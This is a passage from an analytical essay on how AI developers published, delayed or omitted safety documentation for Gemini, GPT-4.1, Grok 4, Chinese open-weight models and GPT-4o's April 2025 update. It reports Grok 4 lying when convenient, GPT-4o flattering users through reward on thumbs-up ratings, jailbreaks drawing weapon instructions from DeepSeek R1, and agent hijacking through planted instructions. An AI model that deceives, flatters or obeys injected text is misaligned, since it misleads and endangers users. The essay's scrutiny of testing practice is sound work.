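By this reasoning, Google's tests of Gemini 2.0 had already covered the release of Gemini 2.5. Google wrote that the earlier results made it confident that the new model was unlikely to reach a critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for one of them, Cyber Uplift 1, at which a model would cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. The March version solved 11 of 28 graduate-level challenges and 4 of 12 meant for experienced professionals. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

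Google's experts found that the model's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were more detailed and accurate than its predecessor's, and that some were potentially usable. But the model did not consistently get anyone through the hardest steps. Outside testers also examined the model, but Google published only its own results.

By Google's own measurements, the safety margin worked as designed, because the alert went off before the model became dangerous by the framework's definition. But the public didn't learn about the alert until some point between 16 April and 9 May, three to six and a half weeks after people started using the model.

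It is unclear whether Google had run its framework's tests by launch day. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April mentioned only other kinds of evaluation. Later that month, the model card listed the framework's tests among the evaluations Google had run before release. In May, Google moved those tests to their own section and removed the wording that said the evaluations took place before release. If Google ran the tests after the 25 March launch, it had no results to withhold that day, but it released its best model without checking it for the dangers named in its own policy.

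The full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed on 17 June, when Google made the model generally available, 12 weeks after its first release.

### The preview argument

Google's position was that full documentation can wait until an experimental model becomes a finished product. This has some merit, because early versions change quickly. On 6 May Google released a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored higher on one programming test (75.6% against 70.4%) and lower on a mathematics competition (83.0% against 86.7%). A long report on the March version would have been partly out of date in six weeks.

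A company that publishes everything on release day will also publish more errors, and critics will hold those errors against it. In the May model card, for example, Google recalculated its results on AI research tasks and replaced its figures on deception with results from newer tests.

Whether the argument works depends on who could already use the model. On 25 March it was available to anyone with an account on AI Studio, Google's website for programmers, and to paying subscribers of the Gemini app. Within a week Google had made it "available to all Gemini users", according to *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025), the company's round-up of 4 April. So even if Google had the policy that Bankston suspected, it had met the condition for publishing about two weeks before the card appeared.

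The label did mean that Google had yet to announce prices, raise the limits on heavy use, or offer the model on Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. These gaps affect companies that want to build products on Gemini, but a teenager who wants help with homework or a person who wants help breaking into a computer doesn't need Vertex AI.

Google could also have restricted access, as it did two months later with Deep Think, a mode that lets Gemini 2.5 Pro consider several hypotheses before it answers. In its *Gemini 2.5* update of May 2025, Google said it was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations and would first offer Deep Think only to trusted testers. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025. This kind of preview matters for safety because the developer learns from a small group before it exposes everyone else.

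A model can also remain experimental for its whole life. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". If a developer publishes a model card only when the preview ends, such a model never gets its own card, however many people use it.

In May, Google itself used a simple remedy for the problem of changing versions. It put the March and May versions side by side in one card, reran some of the cyber tests on the newer one, and stated where it was relying on the older results.

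### GPT-4.1: a model below the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card, and promoted it as more capable than its earlier model GPT-4o. When reporters asked about a system card, OpenAI answered that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one. Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April with a safety report.

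The factual claim is correct. Google's two cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro happen to contain scores for several OpenAI models, mostly ones that OpenAI had reported itself:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 79.7% | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 49.3% | 38.0% | 69.1% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 41.6% | 13.8% | 62.5% | 49.4% |

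GPT-4.1 scored below o3 in every row of the table, but o3 was not yet public when GPT-4.1 came out. Compared with the two older OpenAI models in the table, GPT-4.1 was weaker at science and better at repairing software, which is the ability closest to hacking. The companies ran the software test with different tools, so small differences mean little. Dangerous capabilities are specific to particular fields, and a model that is behind the frontier overall can still be ahead of most of its developer's other models in one of them.

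A more basic problem with the definition is that "frontier" describes a model's rank, and whether a model can help someone do serious harm doesn't depend on its rank. Suppose a model becomes useful to a bioterrorist at a score of 60 on some scale. When the best model scores 50, no model can help the terrorist. Once the best scores 80, a model that scores 65 can help even though it is well behind the frontier. As the best models improve, a company that documents only those will leave increasingly capable models undocumented.

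OpenAI had earlier evaluated the safety of GPT-4o and found some risks, all below the level at which the company would have refused to release it. Kahn and Nolan observe that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had passed that level. The report on o3 helps a little, because it suggests an upper limit on what a weaker model from the same company can do. It doesn't show how GPT-4.1 behaves, for instance how often it refuses a harmful request or gives in to a user who insists, because those behaviours depend on each model's own training.

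Still, there is a reasonable case for not writing a full card for every minor model. Experts who can test for biological or cyber dangers are scarce, and testing lesser models leaves them less time for the best one. Developers also release models in families and revise them often. By 2026 Google was releasing four small models in 106 days, as Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Hardly anyone would have read hundreds of pages about each. OpenAI could add that it had kept its word, since both versions of the White House commitments exempt a model that falls short of its maker's best.

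This argument supports publishing a short document, but OpenAI used it to justify publishing no system card. OpenAI could have told customers in two pages which tests it had run on GPT-4.1 itself, which results it had carried over from another model, and why it thought those results applied to GPT-4.1.

### Grok 4: tests without results

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and later described its scores on academic and industry benchmarks as a new state of the art. It published no safety document. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the competing company Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

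Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Nolan asked xAI whether a system card existed or would be published, and the company didn't answer (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

Users found that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a political subject, such as Israel and Palestine, it sometimes searched the internet for Musk's views before answering. xAI confirmed this and explained that the model reasons that an AI has no opinions but that xAI made it, so it looks up what the company or Musk has said. When asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, Grok 4 also searched the web and found a joke about an earlier version of Grok, which had praised Hitler the week before and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's standing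 instructions to fix these faults and published the new ones. The company deserves some credit for this, since readers can see exactly what it changed.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August 2025. That is the day xAI last updated it, so it may have put up a first version earlier. Nolan found none on 17 July. The wait was therefore between one and six weeks.

The most important results in the card concern biology. xAI removed the safeguards and gave Grok 4 the text questions from two specialist tests. On the first, which involves finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, human experts get 38.4% right. Grok 4 got 47% through the API and 44% in the web version. On the second, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in work with viruses, experts get 22.1% right. Grok 4 got 60% through the API and 71% on the web. xAI named biology as its area of highest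 concern and wrote that it had deployed filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It warned that a high score measures knowledge that could contribute to a weapon, not the risk that somebody builds one.

To keep Grok 4 from helping with cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing it to refuse. The model solved 43% of 40 hacking challenges, and outside testers judged it weaker than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack.

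xAI also reported how often the model lies. In this test, a questioner puts the model in a situation where a lie would be convenient and separately asks what it believes. Grok 4 contradicted its own stated belief in 43% of cases, even with an instruction to be honest. Overall, xAI judged that with its safeguards the model presented a low risk.

The card's findings mostly differed from what outsiders had already found. The card doesn't mention the searches for Musk's opinions or the trouble over the surname. Its score for political bias comes from comparing the tone of answers to paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, so a model could do well on it and still search for its owner's views. An ordinary user, meanwhile, is unlikely to notice that Grok 4 is better than virologists at solving problems in a virology laboratory. A researcher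 with the test questions could have measured this, but only on the version with safeguards, because only xAI had the version without them.

The Grok 4 release therefore gives some support to both positions. Within days, users found odd behaviour that xAI had apparently missed. But they had no easy way to find the result that mattered most for safety, so they needed xAI to publish it.

The card also leaves open the question Marks asked in July. xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers", meaning those of August, with the safeguards it had by then, and did not state when it had switched on the biological filters. If they were running on 9 July, customers lacked only the documentation. If xAI added them later, the public had unfiltered access for some weeks to a model that outperformed experts on these tests.

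### Three reasons compared

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | 25 March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Reason for no document | The model was experimental | The model was not at the frontier | None |
| First safety document | Card of 16 April | OpenAI planned none | Card, by 20 August |
| Dangerous-capability results | By 9 May | OpenAI planned none | By 20 August |
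| What outsiders could not know meanwhile | That it had passed Google's cyber alert threshold | Whether it was riskier than GPT-4o | That it beat experts on biology tests, and which filters it had |

Google's argument only delays its report, because a preview normally becomes a finished product and the company then owes one. OpenAI's argument would excuse it from ever publishing a card, because a model that is behind the frontier in April will be further behind by Christmas. But OpenAI told its customers plainly that no card was coming, so they did not have to wait for one. Google's customers heard on 2 April that its report was "forthcoming" and could not tell whether that meant days or months.

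xAI's position was the weakest. Hendrycks's assurance answers the charge that xAI had done no testing, and there is no reason to doubt him. But it also removes the best excuse for silence. If xAI had the results in July, it could have published them in July. A reader who knows only that a company ran "dangerous capability" tests has learned nothing about the danger.

xAI's next card makes it possible to check part of OpenAI's reasoning, which was that tests of a stronger model make tests of a weaker one unnecessary. Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper version of Grok 4, and in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) the company reported the same kinds of tests for it. On dangerous knowledge the reasoning mostly holds. Grok 4 Fast got 54.5% on the virology test, against at least 60% for Grok 4, and solved 30% of the hacking challenges, against 43%. Only on a quiz about cyberattack did it come out slightly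 ahead, with 81.4% against 79%.

The reasoning fails for behaviour. xAI scores political bias from 0 (none) to 1, and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79, compared with 0.36 for Grok 4. Some of the difference may come from the models' standing instructions. xAI gave Grok 4 explicit instructions meant to reduce bias and lying, but left out the ones against lying for Grok 4 Fast. Those instructions are part of what customers get, however, so a customer who relied on the Grok 4 card would have greatly underestimated the cheaper model's political bias.

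Nobody appears to have traced any harm to the missing documents. Grok's praise for Hitler, the worst episode of that summer, came from an earlier version, so a card for Grok 4 could not have prevented it. Users also saw offensive answers from Grok 4, but xAI seems to have learned of the cause only after release, so it could not have described it in a card on 9 July.

The lack of traced harm is weak evidence that the gaps were safe, because an attacker who gets help from a chatbot has no reason to mention it, and only the developer has the logs. Even without an attack, the gaps left people to make decisions without useful information, a harm that won't make the news. A hospital's security staff would have wanted to know in March that Google expected its models might soon make serious attacks ten times cheaper. A firm choosing between Grok 4 and a competitor in July might have cared that Grok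 4 lied in 43% of the cases where lying was convenient.

### What xAI and Google have published since

xAI changed its practice soon after the Grok 4 card. It dated the Grok 4 Fast card 19 September 2025 and wrote there that it had run its evaluations before release, on a nearly final version of the model. This answers for Grok 4 Fast the question about timing that it had left open for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), of 7 April 2026, covers biological and other weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, and follows the company's published safety framework. It remains unconfirmed whether xAI published documents on time for the later models, Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7.

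Google's record is easier to follow because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the company's cards with the date each was last updated. If a card was last updated on the day its model came out, it must have been available that day. This is true of the cards for Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it includes more information than earlier cards. So on timing, at least, Google has done since late 2025 what its critics asked for in April 2025.

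In July 2026 there was nevertheless a claim that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable safety report. The claim is partly right, but Gemini 3.5 Flash does have a model card. Google announced the model at its developer conference in May 2026. *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the release date as 19 May, and Google's list gives the same date for the card.

Google published a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro but not for its successor, Gemini 3.5. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains, for instance, how the company worked with specialists to estimate the cost of each step in several real cyberattacks, so that it could judge how much a model might save the attacker. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind promised "full results" in such reports and summaries in the model cards, but in mid-2026 Gemini 3 Pro was the only model with a full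 report there.

Google made a similar argument for Gemini 3.5 Flash to the one OpenAI had made for GPT-4.1. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company had tested the generally more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro for severe risks, and it had reached no critical level. Google saw no material increase in the relevant abilities, so it was confident that Gemini 3.5 Flash wouldn't reach one either. Because earlier models in the series had passed the alert threshold for cyber risks, Google ran extra tests in that field. It reported that the new model was still below the critical level but didn't publish the scores.

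This is much better than what OpenAI did in 2025, since a reader can see the reasoning and dispute it, and there are grounds for doing so. According to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026), Google advertised the model as better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at practical programming and at tasks where it acts on its own. The scores in the card support this. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 76.2% on a test of command-line work, against 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 57.9% on a test of financial analysis, against 43.0%. It did worse on academic questions and abstract puzzles.

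Epoch AI's overall index rates the two models almost equally, at 155 and 156, so Google was probably right that the newer model was no more capable in general. But the newer model was stronger in the skills that an automated hacker needs, so an outside expert would most want to see the unpublished cyber scores.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), which dates from July, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data and known limitations, and to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) for risks and safeguards. These references keep each card short and let Google publish one even for a modest model like Flash-Lite, which it built for jobs like translation and sorting text. By publishing a card for every small model, Google has shown that a developer can manage the work OpenAI avoided in 2025 if it can reuse material from its other cards.

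Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model of the family, has no card on Google's list. This is not a breach, because Google didn't release the model. Engadget reported in May that it would come out the following month, and in September Shao described the latest Pro model as repeatedly delayed.

Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, with restricted access at first. The list includes a card for it dated 13 October. That is the date of the latest update, so the card may have been there from the start, or customers may have waited up to 13 days for it. Google could settle such questions by also showing when each card was first published.

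## Chinese model releases from 2021 to 2026: test results left to outsiders

In 2025, critics complained that Google and xAI made them wait weeks for a safety document, but Chinese developers usually published none. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that nine leading Chinese developers had published safety-test results for about one in 28 of their releases.

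Many of these companies also publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders run the tests themselves. Google, OpenAI and xAI could not have used this defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, because they kept those models on their own servers. The Chinese releases therefore raise the new question of whether a developer that publishes a model's weights is still obliged to publish an account of what the model can do.

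### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis listed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

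A result counted only if the developer had tied it to a named model and given either a number or a substantive conclusion. It could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. General assurances that a company had tested a model or trained it for safety did not count, so Dan Hendrycks's statement that xAI had tested Grok 4 would not have qualified.

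Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported the main figures on 9 October, and they divide the releases as follows:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A specific safety result, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A specific safety result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Unexplained | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| All releases | 857 | 100% |

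The 13 releases in the third row are those left after subtracting the 31 with results and the 813 with no disclosure from the total. Reuters does not explain them. They probably fall between those two groups, for example because a developer mentioned safety tests of a particular model without giving a result. Even if all 13 had results, the share of releases with results would rise only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

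### How to read the 3.6%

SemiAnalysis measured what companies publish, and it acknowledges that a company that publishes nothing may still have tested its models thoroughly. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast reports on a two-week trip there and disputes the common American belief that China doesn't care about AI safety. He cites the growth in Chinese research papers on AI safety, among other evidence.

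SemiAnalysis's counting method also lowers the percentage. It treated each size and version of a model as a separate release and did not carry results over from one to another. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published a thorough safety report only on the largest, SemiAnalysis would record results for one release in eight, or 12.5%, even though most people would say the company had documented its new model. A competitor that released one size and published only a toxicity score would get 100%. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank companies by their percentages.

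Still, the strict rule makes sense because a buyer can't safely assume that one version of a model behaves like another. Grok 4 Fast, for example, was far more politically biased than Grok 4. But some American documentation would also fail the rule. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refers readers to a different model's card for its risks, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

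SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers, so the study doesn't show how much worse the Chinese record is. The Indian Express, which carried the Reuters story, adds only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major launches. A single percentage for nearly six years also can't show a trend. Hardly any developer anywhere published dangerous-capability tests in 2021, and a company that began publishing them this year would still have all its older releases counted against it.

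Reports from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, suggest that the gap isn't simply between the United States and China. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantive tests for capabilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism. xAI, also American, was among the other four. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral).

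SemiAnalysis's most serious finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control (a model escaping its operators' direction). This finding doesn't depend on how SemiAnalysis counted model sizes, and a developer could have avoided the criticism by publishing one such report on one model. A release needed only a toxicity score to be counted among the 31, so the 3.6% figure probably overstates how often readers could learn anything about severe risks.

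### DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek describes its models' abilities in detail but says very little about their dangers. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, along with a paper on how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers. The paper compares R1 with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It also reports that worked examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-3, made R1 perform worse, so DeepSeek recommended that users simply describe the problem.

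DeepSeek said in the same paper that it had trained R1 to be harmless, and that this training made R1 refuse some questions in a Chinese quiz and so score lower than an older DeepSeek model. The paper included no safety test results, so readers could not tell whether the training had worked.

Those results came about eight months later, in September 2025, when Nature published a revised, peer-reviewed version of the paper to which DeepSeek had added safety tests. The company rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It claimed a better rating for the model when combined with its "risk control system", which filters conversations on DeepSeek's own service.

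Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a commentary from the China Media Project, cites a finding from DeepSeek's papers that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The commentary also casts doubt on whether the filter solved the problem. On DeepSeek's website, where the filter was presumably running, the project's staff got R1 to explain how to make anthrax and napalm within about five minutes, using a trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier. Media researchers may not be the best judges of whether such instructions would work, but the model should have refused either way.

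People who download R1 don't get the website's filter, so the relevant rating for them is the moderate one, not the better rating for the filtered version.

So DeepSeek could test a model for safety and publish the results when it put the work through peer review, but it doesn't seem to do this regularly. A forum post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, says the company "did no documented safety testing whatsoever" before publishing the weights of a later model, V3.2.

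DeepSeek has a general document on how its models work. According to Arab 48, the company writes that it evaluates and attacks its models to find faults, manages risks internally, and uses special training data to bring the models closer to human values. It also admits that the models can give false information and that it can't fully prevent this. None of this would help a hospital choose between two versions of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored below average in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety.

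### Can outsiders do the testing?

A defender of these companies can reply that the published weights are better than a model card, because researchers can use them to test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's claims.

This reply is stronger than it may sound. Only xAI could test Grok 4 without its safeguards, whereas any laboratory with enough computers can switch off an open-weight model's filters, train away its refusals and measure what it can then do. The laboratory can also examine the model's internal calculations. A second laboratory can repeat the work exactly because the model stays the same, while a company can change a hosted model between tests.

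Researchers who test closed models also need the company's tolerance, because the company can close their accounts. It can't stop a test this way when the model runs on the researchers' own machines. OpenAI closed the China Media Project's accounts after the staff had tried just one of their jailbreak prompts, which reflects well on OpenAI's safeguards but ended the test.

Governments have used this access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 drew attention in June 2026 because it seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then assessed the model. Z.ai had published no results of its own on how secure GLM-5.2 was when it worked as an agent.

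CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to go through her email, and one message might contain a hidden instruction to send her files to a stranger. CAISI planted instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents, making 12 combinations. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on a set of practice cases to find which worked best against each model in each combination, then measured how often that attack succeeded on fresh cases. A real attacker would also practice first, and using fresh cases keeps an attack that succeeded by chance in practice from inflating the score.

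GLM-5.2's safeguards resisted hijacking to some extent, but less well than those of the American closed models in the comparison. CAISI could test the closed models too because this check doesn't require open weights. The tester imitates an attacker who sends an email containing malicious instructions, which takes no access to the model's internals.

In an earlier CAISI evaluation, from 30 September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. R1-0528 is an open-weight model, so anyone who suspects the American agency of bias against a Chinese competitor can download it and repeat the jailbreak test. Several private testers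 had already found serious weaknesses in the original R1, although they tested it mostly in English rather than Chinese.

The evaluation appeared four months after DeepSeek released R1-0528. The wait was shorter for GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute published a study of it and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026, at least ten days after the excitement over GLM-5.2. Outsiders can't begin until the weights are out, so they can hardly be faster, while the developer has the model for weeks or months before release.

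Outside testers also can't test everything. The nine companies in SemiAnalysis's study released about three models a week, some without public weights, and government testers pick only a few famous ones. A large model needs expensive hardware to run, and some of the best biology tests use questions that their makers keep private. Open weights make a developer's test results easier to check, but they don't replace those results.

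### After the download

By the time CAISI reported on R1-0528, people had been making copies for four months, and DeepSeek could neither recall nor repair them.

DeepSeek can publish a safer version, and careful companies will switch to it, but a criminal who is happy with the old version will keep it. A warning about an open model therefore works best on the people who were least likely to misuse it, and does nothing to stop someone who wants help with an attack. It is still useful to careful users. For example, a bank that learns that agents built on a certain model are easy to hijack can stop using that model for its email.

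People can also change their copies of a model. In the last stages of training, a language model learns to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can undo much of this by training it a little more on examples in which it complies. Filters are even easier to remove because they are separate programs that the person running the model can leave out. CAISI notes that users who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards.

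People often continue a model's training to make it better at, say, law or Portuguese, and then publish the result. Most of these changes are harmless. Chinese models have become the usual starting point. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were based on Chinese models in September 2025. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the share was roughly 70% by October 2026. A safety fault in a popular Chinese model can therefore turn up in thousands of products whose users have never heard of its maker. If the original model came without test results, the people who build on it can't tell whether their changes have made it more dangerous.

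Before releasing a model, a developer can train a copy of it to be as harmful as possible and measure what harm it could do. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, and published the results. If the copy turns out to be dangerous, the developer can still withhold the weights. An outsider who runs the same test after release can only report the danger, because the weights are already public.

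How much this matters depends on what people can already download. A small model that translates slightly better than last year's gives an attacker nothing new, and most of the 813 undocumented releases are probably of this kind. The argument for testing first applies to the few open models that are more capable than all earlier ones. GLM-5.2 was one of these if the claims about it were right, because anyone could then download abilities that had previously existed mainly on American companies' servers.

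### What the Chinese government asks for

Chinese developers answer to the state more than their publication record suggests. Since 2023 they have had to register every AI model meant for public use with regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian studied more than 6,000 of these records. The authorities set up the registry to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability, not to find out whether a model can design a weapon.

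The registry also tracks families of models rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, made when the company first filed, and Qian writes that updates are generally invisible. A model with new abilities can therefore count as one the state already knows. SemiAnalysis makes the opposite error by treating each size as a new model that needs its own results.

SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. Unlike California's SB 53, which covers frontier models, the rules do not require developers to assess a model because it is very capable, or to publish the assessment. Regulating applications makes some sense, because the same model may be harmless in a translation tool and harmful as a companion for lonely teenagers. But a rule for services doesn't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer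 to break into a network, because that person isn't offering a service.

The rules for services do have some force. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that an edition of the Future of Life Institute's index found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. But its reviewers praised China's binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and thought these held Chinese companies to a stronger baseline than their Western competitors on some points.

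On 14 September 2026, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a new version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The framework lists risks that American safety researchers would recognise: a model may acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, or hide what it can do. The committee also warns that poorly monitored agents with access to networks and files can take real actions outside their limits. According to SemiAnalysis, however, the framework imposes no mandatory duties that depend on a model's capabilities. The government has left companies to decide whether to publish any tests, although only testing could detect the dangers it describes.

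No Chinese public body has supplied the missing test results either. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025, calls itself the counterpart of the British and American institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models.

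In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT anonymised most of the results. A company that uses one of the 15 models may therefore be unable to find out whether its model is one of the two rated high-risk.

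So a Chinese developer may have told its government much that it hasn't told its users. That could be enough for Chinese citizens if their regulators ask the right questions. It does little for a German firm or a Brazilian university that runs the same weights, because German and Brazilian regulators haven't seen the file.

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 items, including AI models, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that while the draft is under discussion, exporters must register these technologies before exporting them. It is less clear what counts as exporting a model, since a model isn't a physical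 item. Registration would give information to the ministry but not to the people who download the model.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could lead the Chinese government to oppose open weights. On the Trivium China Podcast, she suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that the government would then close off access rather than share what had happened. Outsiders would lose access to new models and could no longer do the tests that the developers hadn't published.

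## Unannounced updates, undisclosed limits and unnamed test models

Unlike a downloaded open-weight model, a hosted model can change overnight and keep the same name. A model card that was accurate at launch then describes a version that nobody can use any more.

OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025 without announcing it. In June 2026 Anthropic limited a new model in a way that users could not see. Several companies have also let the public try unreleased models without saying whose they were. The companies had reasons for keeping quiet, some of them good.

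### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what followed.

Users soon noticed that the model agreed with almost anything and praised them excessively, a fault known as sycophancy. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it was calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with aphorisms praising hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

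OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Most users therefore had the flattering version for about four days.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal helped to weaken the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's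 memory of earlier conversations may also have increased sycophancy for some users. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the model's sycophancy put users themselves at risk.

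OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to a new version with reactions to the old one, and these users liked it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and its A/B tests also partly measure approval, because the reactions they count include thumbs-up clicks. A model that wins approval through flattery will do well on such a test, and a larger trial would only have measured approval more precisely.

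Users eventually found the fault, as the discovery position would predict, but they found it by describing what bothered them. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had similarly said that the model "felt" slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI relied on its good metrics instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

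OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It hadn't recognised the sycophancy, so it couldn't have warned people about it, but it could have told them that it had started training on their ratings and that some testers found the tone different. A user whose business plan ChatGPT suddenly called brilliant had no way to tell whether the plan had improved or the model had become more sycophantic.

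### What OpenAI promised

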